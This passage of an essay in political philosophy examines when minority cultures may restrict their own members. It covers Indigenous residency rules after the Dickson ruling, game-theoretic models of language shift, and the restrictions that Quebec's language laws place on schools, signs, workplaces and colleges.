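The dissent by Justices Sheilah Martin and Michelle O'Bonsawin is much closer to Kymlicka's view. They would have used section 25 to give Indigenous rights strong protection against challenges from outsiders, but generally not against challenges from members. They would also have limited the section to rights that are unique to Indigenous peoples, and other governments have residency rules too. Nor did they think the rule was necessary to maintain the First Nation's distinctive culture.

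They then asked whether the rule was justified under section 1 of the Charter, which permits reasonable limits on rights. They accepted its aim of connecting self-government with the homeland. But they found that the First Nation had not shown it had seriously considered alternatives, such as reserving one seat for a citizen who lived elsewhere, so they would have struck the rule down.

Justice Malcolm Rowe disagreed with the other six about whether the Charter applied. According to Indigenous Watchdog's *Government Commitments*, he held that it applies to an Indigenous community's internal governance only if the community's government is strongly connected to a federal or provincial one. He would therefore have upheld the rule without considering section 25.

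Koshan and colleagues criticise Martin and O'Bonsawin for setting a test that hardly any Indigenous law could meet. They also point out that the First Nation has its own constitution, and that it opposed applying the Charter both when it negotiated self-government and in this case. They draw on the legal scholar Gordon Christie, who argued in 2003 that section 25 should not yet shield structures that colonial governments had imposed on Indigenous communities, but should strongly protect institutions the communities had built themselves. This helps to distinguish Dickson's case from Lovelace's, because the Vuntut Gwitchin wrote their own rule, whereas Parliament wrote the one that excluded Lovelace.

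The rule may still have been unfair to Dickson. The dissenters' suggestion of a reserved seat was a good one, because it would have given citizens in Whitehorse a voice and kept every other councillor on the land. But the case for judges imposing it is weaker, because the rule did not silence anyone or put anyone out of their home, and citizens can still argue for changing the rule. Koshan and colleagues note that Dickson won a seat on the council in 2025, presumably after meeting the requirement. That doesn't show the requirement was easy to meet in the years when her son's care kept her in Whitehorse.

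In 2025 the Federal Court applied the majority's test in three more challenges to residency rules, and the First Nation won each time. The applicant in *Houle v. Swan River First Nation* lived in the city of St. Albert but visited the reserve often. In *Donald-Potskin v. Sawridge First Nation*, the applicant had recently served as a councillor while living elsewhere. The applicant in *Cunningham v. Sucker Creek First Nation 150A* had strong ties to the community and lived only 12 kilometres from the reserve. The First Nation required candidates to have lived on the reserve for six months.

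In *Cunningham*, Justice Strickland found that the requirement reflected a custom older than the community's treaty. She found that it also reflected wâhkôhtowin, a principle of Cree law about kinship, respect, reciprocity and people's relationship with the land. She declined to balance that principle against other considerations herself. She reasoned that courts should consider Indigenous difference as the community understands it, so the applicant's closeness to the reserve was not decisive.

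Koshan and colleagues welcome this restraint. But if the claim of a person who lives 12 kilometres away conflicts irreconcilably with the rule, the third step of the test will rarely help anyone who challenges such a rule, and much will depend on the fourth. A First Nation that adopted Santa Clara's membership rule today would probably violate the guarantees of equality between men and women. Those guarantees would not help a religious dissenter, and the *Dickson* majority did not settle what other limits might protect a dissenter.

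### How to tell whether members can leave

Even Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, accepts that the role and scope of a right of exit depend on the group, the society outside it and the position of the person who wants to leave. A colony's mechanic can therefore find it easy to leave while his wife finds it nearly impossible. To find out whether exit protects members, a researcher should look first at those with the least schooling, the least money and the most dependents.

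If nobody ever leaves a colony, its members may be content or trapped, so counting departures is not enough to show whether they are free to leave. Outsiders are also poor judges of what other people's conformity means. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents that school would not corrupt them, while many French feminists saw the headscarves only as submission.

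A more informative test would be to make leaving easier and see what happened. Suppose a province offered every adult Hutterite a year's rent and a place at a trade school. If hardly anyone accepted, the colonies could say with much more confidence that people stayed because they wanted to. If a third of the young women left within a year, the fact that they had stayed until then would have been poor evidence that they consented. A researcher could also ask whether daughters leave as often as sons, how leavers are living five years later, and whether their parents will still see them. The answers would probably understate the obstacles, since they would come mostly from people who had managed to leave.

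Leaving could still damage family ties. A colony has to let people go, but no court can make a mother welcome her son, and her freedom of association includes the freedom not to see him. The son may still be free to leave in the sense that matters for most rules. If he knows he can earn a living in town and decides to stay, he has a weak complaint about having to wear black or attend church every day, but he would have a strong complaint about a beating even if he could leave the next morning.

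Young children can't leave, so a community can't justify what it does to them by saying they stayed. It may teach them its language and faith, but it must also teach them enough to manage in the nearest town.

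## When individual choices add up to a loss that members did not want

Luc and Hélène are free to leave French-speaking Quebec, but they do not want to. If most of their neighbours, like them, want French to last but want an English school for their own child, a law that keeps all the children in French schools may serve what these parents want rather than override it, because it may be the only way to make French last.

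The crews of a fishing village can face the same problem. Each crew earns more by catching more, whatever the others do, and together they empty the bay. They might all vote for a binding catch limit even though each would have ignored a voluntary one. A restriction that solves this kind of collective action problem can be justified by what living members want, without appealing to unborn speakers or to the worth of French in itself. Kymlicka's rule left open which choice counts when a people's votes conflict with their family decisions, and this reasoning suggests that it may be the vote.

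### A ban that every family would vote for

Suppose a town has 100 French-speaking families with children in French schools, and an English school offers to take any of them. Switching makes a family 3 units better off, measured by how much it cares, because English opens up better jobs. But each switch also makes French a little less useful and less present in the town, which leaves every family 0.05 units worse off, including the one that switches.

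A family that switches gains 3 and loses 0.05 from its own switch, a net gain of 2.95. That net gain is the same however many others switch, so all 100 families do. Each family has then gained 3 and lost 100 × 0.05 = 5, which leaves it 2 worse off than before. All 100 would therefore vote for a ban on switching. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. A mother could consistently vote for the ban and, if it failed, enrol her daughter in the English school.

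The conclusion depends on the size of the loss. At 0.02 per switch, each family would lose 2 if every family switched, but would still end up 1 better off. French would decline just as fast, and nobody would have a reason to stop it. The break-even point is 0.03, and enrolment figures can't show whether a town's loss per switch is above or below that.

Families also differ. Suppose sixty of them still lose 0.05 from each switch, but forty care less about French and lose only 0.02.

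| | If all 100 switch | If a ban keeps all 100 in French schools |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 families | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 |
| Each of the 40 families | 3 − 2 = +1 | 0 |

The ban passes by 60 votes to 40. The sixty get what they wanted, but they impose the ban on the forty, who would have been better off without it. The sixty would gain nothing by binding only themselves and leaving the forty free to switch. If the forty switched and the sixty stayed, each of the sixty would lose 40 × 0.05 = 2, the same amount they would lose if everyone switched.

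The sixty families could compensate the forty, though. The ban leaves the sixty better off by 120 in total and the forty worse off by 40. If each of the sixty gave up 0.8, each of the forty could receive 1.2, and all 100 families would prefer the ban with compensation to free switching. The compensation might be excellent English lessons in the French schools, funded by taxpayers. If the majority wants the ban but refuses to give up anything for it, the minority has some reason to doubt how much the majority gains.

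A charge for switching could also replace the ban. If it were set at 3, none of these families would switch, but a family with an unusual need, such as a child who has already failed in a French school, could still pay to do so. The drawback is that rich families could switch without any special need. Quebec's unsubsidised English private schools work a little like such a charge and have the same drawback.

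### Families that would stay if the others did

In that town, a family that switches keeps most of what it values about French. Camille would come home from her English school to a French-speaking street. With a smaller language, a family may not be able to rely on its neighbors in this way. If one school runs a village's only classes, choir and football team in the old language, a family that leaves the school loses nearly all of what it values about the language.

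Suppose a family that keeps French gets 0.05 from it for each family that keeps it, itself included. A family that switches gets 3 instead, whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma fits on the same scale if French is worth 5 to each family when all 100 keep it.

| A family's payoff when | Prisoner's dilemma (switchers still enjoy the language) | Assurance game (switchers lose it) |
|---|---|---|
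| Everyone stays | 5 | 5 |
| It alone switches | 7.95 | 3 |
| Everyone switches | 3 | 3 |
| It alone stays | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In both games everyone would rather have 5 than 3, but in the assurance game nobody gains by leaving a school that everyone else attends. A family does better by staying if more than 59 others stay, and better by switching if fewer than 59 do. An outcome where everyone stays can therefore last, but so can one where everyone switches, and families that would happily have stayed may leave because they expect others to leave.

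Bank runs work this way. Depositors who would have left their money alone rush to withdraw it when they think others will. Deposit insurance prevents the rush, usually without paying out much. A government could promise to keep the village school open and fully staffed for ten years, however few children enrol. Or parents could sign a pledge that takes effect only when seventy families have signed, so no signer risks being left behind. If families believe the guarantee, a ban adds nothing. The same pledge would be much less reliable in a prisoner's dilemma, because every family would rather be one of the thirty that didn't sign, and those that had signed would gain by breaking their word.

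The guarantee has to cover what people fear. A government can keep teachers in a school, but it can't supply classmates, because having others to speak a language with is a participatory good. Parents who fear that their children will have no classmates need the pledge more than the promise about staff.

### Laitin's tipping game

David Laitin, an American political scientist, has studied language choices of this kind in several countries. In *Language and states* (1990), he adapted a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, whose model showed how a neighbourhood can change quickly from nearly all white to nearly all Black once some residents expect others to sell. In Laitin's version, parents weigh what a language will earn their children against the respect they themselves will gain or lose within their own group. Both depend on how many other parents have already chosen each language.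 Laitin scores the two considerations from 1 to 4 and adds them, though he admits he has no justification for adding them.

In *A Theory of Political Identities*, Laitin applies the model to former Soviet republics. Governments there wanted people who relied on Russian to return to the national language. School principals, publishers and parents had good reason to wait for others to switch first, even if they would all have been better off once everyone had switched. Many therefore voted for language laws and then evaded them in private. Laitin concludes that the size of the vote for such a law does not predict whether the revival will succeed.

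He finds a similar pattern among immigrants. Parents may all agree that it would be better if the whole community kept its language, but each wants their own child to be fluent in the national language before other people's children have taken the middle-class jobs. Part of the benefit of fluency disappears when every child is fluent, because a child has no advantage over classmates who speak English equally well. If some of the 3 in the worked example comes from this advantage, families end up even worse off than calculated when they all switch.

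Laitin's earlier paper describes how nationalists in Catalonia, Flanders, Quebec and the Basque Country tried to get past the tipping point by making it less worthwhile to use the other language. Some formed vigilante groups that publicly humiliated people who voted for the revival but undermined it in private. Others used the law, for example by requiring private schools to teach the same languages as public ones.

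If a community is in an assurance game, it should need coercion only for a time. Once enough families have come back, each has its own reason to stay, and the government can let the law lapse. In a prisoner's dilemma, the law has to remain for as long as families are tempted to leave. So if defenders of a language law say, decades after it passed, that repeal would empty the schools, they can't also say that the law only helped people reach an outcome they would then maintain freely.

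The preferences in these games can also change. In 1993 Laitin lived with a Russian-speaking family near Narva, on Estonia's border with Russia. Liuba Grigor'ev, the mother, could barely greet anyone in Estonian, but she began to study it obsessively because she feared deportation. By the end of 1994 she had passed the citizenship examination, though she still thought of herself as Russian. Laitin expects that what she did for practical reasons may seem natural to her grandchildren. French-speaking families that switched schools for jobs might change in the same way. The parents would feel a loss of 5, and their grandchildren might feel none. The argument from members' own wishes is therefore strongest before a shift and weakens with each generation after it.

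### Why considerate people abandon their own language

Besides choosing schools, people choose a language every time they start a conversation. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs explains these choices by two habits, in work that led to his book *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011). People learn a language faster and better the more often they expect to use it. They also tend to speak the language whose weakest speaker in the group speaks it best, a habit he calls maximin because it maximises the minimum level of competence.

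*The linguistic territoriality principle* (Van Parijs 2010) gives the example of three Flemings and a French speaker in conversation. If they scored their language skills out of ten, the French speaker might score 3 in Dutch and the weakest of the Flemings 6 in French. The lowest score is higher in French than in Dutch, so they speak French, though three of the four are native Dutch speakers. Then a Swede joins them who scores 9 in English, 2 in French and 0 in Dutch. The others all score at least 5 in English, so all five switch to English, which is nobody's native language.

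Everyone in this group was only trying to avoid leaving somebody out, and no one looked down on Dutch or tried to harm it. But each such conversation gives people less practice in Dutch and less reason to learn it, which makes Dutch less likely to be the best choice next time. Van Parijs (2010), in *Linguistic Justice and the territorial imperative*, names this result after the political scientist Jean Laponce: "the kinder the people, the unkinder the languages". Languages can coexist for centuries while their speakers keep apart, but the weaker language gives way to the stronger one when the speakers begin to trade, work and have children together.

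Van Parijs then argues that shopkeepers and parents choosing a school face the same problem as the 100 families in the worked example. A shopkeeper who insists on the local language loses customers to competitors who don't. People could keep up the local language voluntarily only by constantly watching and punishing one another, and he thinks a well-designed law would be much less of a burden.

He also thinks a law makes it easier to refuse politely. A clerk who won't speak a customer's language can stay friendly by blaming a silly law, whereas refusing by choice would be rude. This helps the clerk, but the customer still goes without service in her own language, and she may resent a government more than she would have resented one stubborn clerk.

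Kruse (2016), in *Maxi-Min Language Use*, argues that maximin is more a norm about how people ought to choose than a description of how they behave. People do sometimes speak a language that leaves someone out, to show off or to keep a secret. But choosing by maximin will still wear down the weaker language if it is common among people who could have used that language.

### An equation for language competition

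In 2003 two applied mathematicians tried to capture this kind of decline in a single equation. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, imagine a population in which everyone speaks either language X or language Y, nobody speaks both, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. With the functions they fitted to data, the equation is:

dx/dt = c·s·(1 − x)·xᵃ − c·(1 − s)·x·(1 − x)ᵃ

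- x is the share of the population that speaks X, so 1 − x speaks Y, and dx/dt is the rate at which X's share changes over time.
- s is the status of X relative to Y, between 0 and 1, and reflects the social and economic opportunities that X offers.
- a measures how strongly a language's appeal depends on its number of speakers.
- c sets the overall speed of change.

The term before the minus sign is the flow of people from Y to X, and the term after it is the flow from X to Y. If a were 1, each outsider would switch to a language spoken by a tenth of the population at a tenth of the rate they would if everyone else spoke it. Abrams and Strogatz collected figures on endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, and found that the average value of a was 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. At 1.31, outsiders would switch to that language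 at only about a twentieth of the full rate. For the Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua declines that they plot, the fitted status of the minority language is between 0.26 and 0.46.

When a is above 1, the two languages cannot coexist permanently, and a language that starts below a tipping point dies out. With a at 1.31 and a status of 0.40, the equation gives a tipping point of about 79 percent of the population, so even a language that 70 percent of people speak would decline. If its status rose to 0.45, the tipping point would fall to about 66 percent and the same language would recover. Abrams and Strogatz cite Quebec French as a case where policy, education and advertising have slowed a language's decline, and they report that both languages can last if a government keeps adjusting status in response to decline.

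Abrams and Strogatz's fit to the data is weak evidence for the mechanism in their model, because many mechanisms can produce a falling curve. They estimated four numbers for each curve, and most of the curves slope downwards. They partly reconstructed the history of Quechua from the share of Catholic masses offered in it. *Language extinction and linguistic fronts* presents a rival model that fits several of the same declines as well or better with a different equation.

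### Models in which both languages last

The equation leaves out bilinguals, the people a minority language most depends on. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* added them and a number, k, the share of people taking up a new language who keep their old one. The weaker language survives alongside a bilingual group if k is above a threshold that depends on status, and dies out otherwise. Seoane and Mira (2017), in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, interpret k as the similarity that speakers perceive between the two languages. They report a fit to Galician and Spanish in north-western Spain with k at 0.71 and Galician's status at 0.46, values at which both languages could last.

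That hopeful result depends on the Galician model's assumption that a bilingual counts as much as a monolingual in attracting others to learn a language. Seoane and Mira describe another model in which only monolinguals attract learners, and one of the languages dies. So in real life it probably matters whether Spanish speakers think of their bilingual neighbours as Galician speakers or as people they can always address in Spanish. The 2012 review *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* found no clear overall picture of when two languages can coexist.

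The original equation implies that a shrinking language loses a larger percentage of its remaining speakers each year. But Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence*, show that the decline levels off in census figures for Welsh in Wales and Swedish in Finland. They assume that people learn a language only if they meet its speakers often enough. In the simplest version of their model, if both languages are common enough for outsiders to learn, each can settle at a share of speakers that matches its relative prestige.

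*Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares models with and without bilinguals in six places. In five of them, bilinguals slowed the shift from speaking only the minority language to speaking only the majority one. Yang and colleagues estimate that English had more prestige than French in Canada as a whole between 1996 and 2017. In Montreal, over almost the same years, they found no difference in prestige and a faster flow from English to French than from French to English. That could suggest that a loss of 0.05 per switch is too high for Montreal today. But Quebec's school law was in force throughout those years, so the estimate can't show what would have happened if people had chosen freely.

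None of these equations represents what people want. A language can decline along the same curve because its speakers are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because each is waiting for the others, or because they are content to change.

### Finding out which game a community is in

The three possibilities predict different answers to a few questions that an interviewer could put to parents.

| | Choice if nearly all others stay | Choice if nearly all others leave | Would prefer everyone to stay rather than everyone to leave? |
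|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Leave | Leave | Yes |
| Assurance game | Stay | Leave | Yes |
| Contented change | Leave | Leave | No |

Most parents' answers to "Do you want the language to survive?" can't distinguish these cases, because the question leaves out what other families will do and what survival would require. Pool's *The Pure Theory of Language Conflict* shows that two groups choosing a common language can face a prisoner's dilemma when the burden of learning is moderate. When the burden is low, they face a game of Chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way. Pool doubts that language conflicts have any universal pattern, so the answer in one country may not hold in another.

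Surveys more often record whether people can speak a language and whether they do. *A behavioural model of minority language shift* (Uriarte and Sperlich, 2021) compiles figures for three languages that have official status and support from schools.

| Language and survey year | Can speak it | Use it |
|---|---|---|
| Basque, 1993 | 22.3% | 11.8% (heard in the street) |
| Basque, 2016 | 28.4% | 12.6% (heard in the street) |
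| Irish, 2011 | 40.6% | 2.13% (daily, outside education) |
| Welsh, 2014 | 19.0% | 13.0% (daily) |

The Basque figures for use come from observers who listened to conversations in public places, while the Irish and Welsh figures come from people's own reports. The three languages therefore can't be ranked on use. Over 23 years, the share of people who could speak Basque rose by about six percentage points, but its use in the street rose by less than one point.

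Low use of Basque doesn't show that more than half of its speakers are indifferent to it, because they often meet people who don't speak it. If 28.4 percent of people speak a language and people meet at random, both will speak it in only about 8 percent of pairs. Uriarte and Sperlich warn that national totals mislead for this sort of reason, so they work town by town. In their model, bilinguals prefer the minority language but can't tell who else speaks it. Some hide their Basque to avoid starting in it and having to switch awkwardly to Spanish, so two people who would both have liked to speak Basque end up speaking Spanish. The model's predictions fit the recorded use of the three languages they studied well.

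The model assumes that bilinguals prefer the minority language, so its fit doesn't prove that they do. An Irish speaker who uses English all day may be hiding a preference for Irish, or may not have one. *Experimental Economics Meets Language Choice* provides better support for the mechanism. It reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs who could use a minority language, and preferred to, often failed to settle on it because neither knew whether the other spoke it. Where this uncertainty is the obstacle, a badge showing that a shop assistant speaks the language could do more than a law, without restricting anyone.

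The Irish gap is the hardest to explain by a shortage of partners. Four in ten people say they can speak the language, so most speakers must meet another on an ordinary day. Perhaps many of them remember only a little from school and said yes anyway, since overstating one's ability on a census form has no consequences. In any case, these figures measure ability and habit, and a government that wanted to justify a ban by its citizens' own wishes would need evidence of those wishes.

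To learn why enrolment is falling, a government could promise in ten districts, but not in ten similar ones, to keep every minority-language school open and well staffed, and publish each spring how many families had enrolled. If enrolment recovered in the districts with the promise, many families there had probably been waiting for others to enrol. If it kept falling, the government would know that reassurance wasn't enough, but it would still have to find out whether the families that left regretted the overall decline.

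### Cheap votes and unwilling families

A referendum may not settle whether members regret the loss, because voting for a language can require very little of the voter. In field notes from Catalonia and Somalia, Laitin describes how support changes as more is required of people. Revival movements win their early victories easily because bilingual road signs and a few hours of television require almost no effort from anyone. When schools begin to teach science and mathematics in the regional language, some parents who vote for the movement send their children to private schools that use the language less.

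Nationalists called such parents hypocrites. The prisoner's dilemma is a kinder explanation, because it predicts that people will vote one way and act the other. But people would also do this if they never cared much about the language and only wanted to look loyal. The two explanations predict different responses to a law that closes the private schools' loophole for everyone and a tax to pay for it. Parents who are really in a prisoner's dilemma should support the law and accept the tax, even though both would apply to them. Parents who only like the idea of the language should lose interest. Van Parijs sets a similar condition in his own proposal, which would give a language its own territory only if enough of its speakers are willing to bear the cost.

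The ballot should be secret, since parents who fear public humiliation will overstate their loyalty. Officials should also look separately at how parents of young children vote. A retired couple can vote to keep other people's children out of English schools without giving up anything themselves, so their votes are poor evidence that the parents want to be bound.

Even if the majority is sincere, the forty families have a complaint. Majorities often impose decisions on minorities, as when a town taxes everyone for street lights that some residents don't want, but deciding how a child will spend her schooldays is a greater imposition than taking a little money. Counting votes also doesn't measure how much each side stands to lose. If an English school were worth 6 to each of the forty instead of 3, free switching would leave each of them 4 better off, for a total gain of 160, and the sixty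 would lose a total of 120, yet the ban would still pass by 60 to 40.

People's free choices constantly deprive others of some company or custom without wronging them. If the forty moved to Ottawa or had no children, French would lose about as much as it does when they switch, and hardly anyone thinks the sixty could forbid that. So it isn't enough for the sixty to answer that each switch harms each of their families by 0.05. Whether switching wrongs anyone doesn't matter when all 100 families want the ban, because everyone has agreed to stop, but once forty object, the sixty have to show that a majority may limit this particular freedom. Kymlicka and Taylor were trying to answer the question of which freedoms a majority may limit with their lists of basic liberties.

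Van Parijs prefers language rules that apply to everyone in a territory over rules based on mother tongue, partly because people can move but can't change their native language. The forty could escape territorial rules by moving, though this would be hard if it meant leaving a job and ageing parents.

The worked example also assumes that every family the ban applies to loses something when French declines. A couple who speak Tagalog at home and would gain 3 from an English school may lose nothing from that decline, in which case the ban solves no collective action problem for them.

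## Whose choices Quebec's language laws restrict

The Tagalog-speaking couple come under the same school rule as Luc and Hélène, though only Luc and Hélène belong to the culture it protects. Quebec also has separate rules for signs, workplaces and colleges. Each restricts a different mix of French speakers, English speakers and allophones, so a justification for one rule may not work for another.

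### Schools

In Quebec, a child can usually attend an English public school only if one parent is a Canadian citizen and either that parent did most of their primary schooling in English in Canada, or the child or a sibling has done most of their schooling in English in Canada. Eligibility therefore does not always match the language a family speaks.

| Parents | Can their child go to an English public school? |
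|---|---|
| Luc and Hélène, who went to French schools in Quebec | No |
| A couple who went to school in Manila and speak Tagalog at home | No |
| A couple who settled permanently from Boston and speak only English | No |
| A Canadian who speaks French at home but went to an English primary school in Ontario | Yes |
| A Canadian who speaks Italian at home but went to an English primary school in Montreal | Yes |

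The rule binds some people in all three language groups and exempts others. It replaced the 1974 language test, which some immigrant parents had coached their small children to pass. The 1977 version counted only a parent's English schooling in Quebec, which excluded families who moved from Toronto. Section 23 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, gave citizens who had gone to primary school in English anywhere in Canada the right to have their children schooled in English. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's narrower rule.

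For the couples from Manila and Boston, the rule is an external protection. Kymlicka includes it among the measures a national minority may need against large-scale settlement. Newcomers can't bring their language rights with them, so public schools teach their children in the local language. He notes that Western majorities generally treat their own immigrants the same way. But the rule also limits members of the culture, such as Luc and Hélène, though less than the internal restrictions Kymlicka describes.

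Levy classifies Quebec's limits on English as external rules, which leaves out Luc and Hélène. But in a footnote to *Classifying Cultural Rights*, he suggests a way to handle such cases by comparing Quebec with France, whose Toubon law of 1994 also tried to protect French from English. Levy doesn't count the Toubon law as an external rule because the pressure in France came mainly from French speakers who were adopting English expressions, and people saw the law as aimed at those speakers.

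The comparison is a reason to ask whose behaviour worried the legislators, as well as whom the law binds. In 1977 they worried mostly about immigrants who chose English schools. Levy was right about the school rule by that test, even though the rule also restricted many French-speaking families. But the answer can change without any change to a law's text, if the law's defenders come to worry more about what French speakers do.

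The families in *Gosselin* were among those the rule restricted. The judges said that equality doesn't always mean identical treatment, because English-speaking Quebecers need schools of their own in a way the majority does not. But the judges also relied on the majority's wish to protect French, so they ruled against these parents partly out of deference to a majority that most of the parents belonged to.

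Some families had meanwhile found a way round the rule. Parents would enrol a child in an unsubsidised English private school for a short time, sometimes less than a year, and then claim that the child had been educated in English and could move to a public English school, along with any siblings. In 2002 the legislature told officials to ignore all time spent in unsubsidised schools.

In *Nguyen v. Quebec* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that the ban went too far. Justice Louis LeBel accepted that a few months in a "bridging school" should not be enough to create a constitutional right, since that would bring back free choice for anyone who could pay. But officials had to consider each child's whole record and could not disregard years of genuine schooling in English. In 2010 the legislature replaced the ban with a points system, under which a child generally needs about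 three years in an unsubsidised school.

Luc and Hélène could therefore pay for a chance at the public English schooling that the families in *Gosselin* were denied. If they paid for at least three years of private English school, Camille might qualify for a public English school. If she then finished primary school in English, her own children would qualify through her. Because this route costs several years of fees, the rule restricts poorer members of the culture more than richer ones.

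### Signs

The 1977 Charter required most commercial signs to be in French only. Valerie Ford sold wool in Pointe-Claire, a Montreal suburb with many English speakers, under a sign that read "laine" and "wool". She and four businesses challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court of Canada struck it down in *Ford v. Quebec* (1988).

The judges held that freedom of expression covers the language people use as well as the message, and that it protects advertising. They accepted that French was vulnerable and that shop signs made it more so. Streets full of English signs led ambitious young French speakers to think that success required English. Immigrants had reason to think they would do better to join the English-speaking community, and English speakers could see little need to learn French. But the judges found that the government had not shown that a ban on other languages was necessary. They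 said it could have required French to be markedly predominant. In a companion case, *Devine v. Quebec*, they upheld rules that required French on invoices and order forms but let businesses add another language.

The government's evidence makes the sign rule harder to classify than Levy suggests. The rule directly stopped people like Ford from using English on their signs, but it was also meant to influence members of the culture. By restricting what young French speakers saw around them, the government hoped to change what they thought about their own prospects. Still, unlike the school rule, which limits where Camille's parents can enrol her, the sign rule leaves Camille free to make up her own mind.

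Within days of the ruling, the legislature used the override clause to bring back the French-only rule for outdoor signs. Three English speakers, the painter John Ballantyne, the designer Elizabeth Davidson and the undertaker Gordon McIntyre, complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which had also heard Sandra Lovelace's complaint. Officials had told McIntyre that his sign, "Kelly Funeral Home", broke the law. In *Ballantyne, Davidson and McIntyre v. Canada* (1993), the Committee found that the rule violated freedom of expression. It reasoned that a state may choose its official languages but may not stop people from using other languages outside the public sphere, and that Quebec could have protected French by requiring signs in both languages.

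The Committee and the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed about whom the rule restricted. The Court had found discrimination because French speakers could advertise in their own language and other people could not. The Committee found none because a French-speaking shopkeeper who wanted English-speaking customers was also forbidden to advertise in English. Both descriptions are accurate, but the Court's better describes the burden, since the French-speaking shopkeeper might lose some trade, while McIntyre could not advertise his business in his own language. Still, the Committee's point shows that the ban restricted French speakers too.

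The Committee also rejected the claim that English-speaking Quebecers were a minority under the article that had protected Lovelace, because English speakers are the majority in Canada as a whole. Several members disagreed. Whether a rule protects a minority or restricts one can depend on which border one uses. Quebec's laws protect French, a minority language in North America, by restricting English speakers, who are a minority within the province.

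In 1993 the legislature allowed other languages on signs as long as French was markedly predominant, roughly as the judges had suggested five years earlier. Since June 2025, this requirement has also covered storefronts with a trademark in another language, so a chain with an English name may keep it there but must surround it with more French. Few of these chains belong to Quebec's culture in any sense, so this part of the law is close to a pure external protection.

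### Work

Employers bear most of the direct burden of the rules on work. They must communicate with their staff in French, and they may not dismiss someone for speaking only French or require another language unless the job needs it. Levy also mentions that businesses with more than fifty employees must operate in French. Bill 96, a 2022 statute that strengthened the Charter of the French Language, lowered that threshold to twenty-five employees, effective June 2025. These firms must satisfy the province's language office that French is in general use at every level, including management.

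Some of these rules give French speakers an option they are free to decline. An employer must write to Hélène in French, but may use English if she asks. Without such guarantees, a firm run by English speakers could require English for promotion. The guarantees protect French speakers from outsiders' economic power and take almost nothing from them. The school rule would work the same way if it guaranteed Camille a place in a French school and let her parents turn it down.

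The requirements for whole firms can restrict members of the culture they protect. A French-speaking founder who sells only to American clients might prefer to run her company in English, but she can't if it grows large enough. The requirements are harder on a newly arrived programmer from Bangalore, who has to learn a language the founder already speaks. He and others like him bear most of the burden of protecting French at work.

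### Colleges and adult education

Students from French high schools may still apply to English CEGEPs, but Bill 96 limited that choice. It capped the English colleges' share of places at 17.5 percent and told them to give priority to applicants with a certificate of eligibility for English schooling. Students without the certificate must also pass a French exit examination to graduate. The cap formally binds the colleges, but it affects French speakers and allophones because a full college turns them away first.

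The Parti Québécois thought this far too weak. Two days after the legislature adopted Bill 96, the party's language spokesman, Pascal Bérubé, called leaving the colleges out of the school rules a grave error, according to the party's *Application de la loi 101 au cégep* (2022). He is now the minister responsible for the French language. The party's allies in the campaign were a group of college teachers, the Regroupement pour le cégep français. In its brief, *La loi 101 au cégep* (2023), the group presents extending the rules to colleges as the main way to reverse the spread of English in Montreal and the rest of Quebec. It argues that this would bring a significant number of French speakers, as well as allophones, back into French-language education.

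If French speakers' choices are part of the problem the teachers want to solve, their proposal resembles the Toubon law, which Levy wouldn't call an external rule. Even when applied to allophones, the proposal is hard to describe as a restriction on outsiders. Suppose the Tagalog-speaking couple's daughter has spent eleven years in French schools, has mostly French-speaking friends and argues with her brother in French. If the school rule is meant to turn people like her into members, as Taylor says of such policies, then she has become one by seventeen. The more students the school rule has turned into members, the more members an extension to colleges would restrict.

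Politicians and journalists have tended to emphasize newcomers. Martin (2026) reports in *Le PQ blâme la CAQ pour le déclin du français* that on 30 August 2026, during the election campaign, PQ leader Paul St-Pierre Plamondon promised to extend Bill 101 to CEGEPs and to the children of temporary immigrants. These children can attend English schools under an exemption, which Bill 96 had limited to three years. That September, a Quebec City newspaper ran an article by Dougherty (2026) headlined *PSPP would stop the children of immigrants from attending English CEGEPs*. The headline was accurate, but a straightforward extension of the school rule would also stop Camille from attending one.

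On 4 June 2026 the previous government, led by the Coalition Avenir Québec, introduced a bill to extend the rules to a different group of students, those in adult education and vocational training. Jean-François Roberge, then the minister responsible, called these programmes a loophole. According to a CBC report carried by the Philippine Canadian Inquirer, *Quebec tables expansion of Bill 101 to English adult education* (2026), only students the government regarded as part of the "historic anglophone" community would have kept access to English programmes. Roberge said the change could affect as many as 27,000 students, but the premier, Christine Fréchette, put the number at 10,000. Benoît Dubreuil, the province's French-language commissioner, said his office was still trying to work out what the data showed. The Eastern Townships School Board warned that the bill could shut out the people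 who most needed the training.

The bill seems to have lapsed with the October election, since the new government is planning legislation that would cover the same students. It would have been the clearest case yet of a limit on members' own choices. A thirty-year-old French speaker who wants to train as a welder in English is choosing for himself, not for a child, and is old enough to know his own interests. The government could argue that because the province pays for the training, it may decide what to fund. That argument would be stronger if the province offered no vocational training in English, but it offers that training to other residents.

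During the debate on Bill 96, the Liberal legislator Jennifer Maccarone complained that the phrase "historic anglophone" divided English-speaking Quebecers into two classes. *National Assembly Adopts Bill 96* (2022), by the QCGN, a network of English-speaking community groups, recounts her complaint. Newcomers from Boston belong to the same language group as families who have lived in Quebec for two centuries, but Bill 96 treats them more like the couple from Manila. In general, officials may keep serving the older community in English, but they are supposed to deal with newcomers in French six months after the newcomers arrive.

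By early December 2026 the extension to CEGEPs was still a plan, and the minority government will need another party's votes to pass it. *Le commissaire à la langue française en faveur de la loi 101 au cégep* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Dubreuil, sent Bérubé two sets of recommendations and supported applying Bill 101 to the colleges. *Quebec language commissioner renews call for restrictions on English universities* (Global News, 2026) reports that Dubreuil has also renewed a call for limits on English universities, and describes concern among English-speaking Quebecers that these institutions are already in difficulty.

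### The override clause

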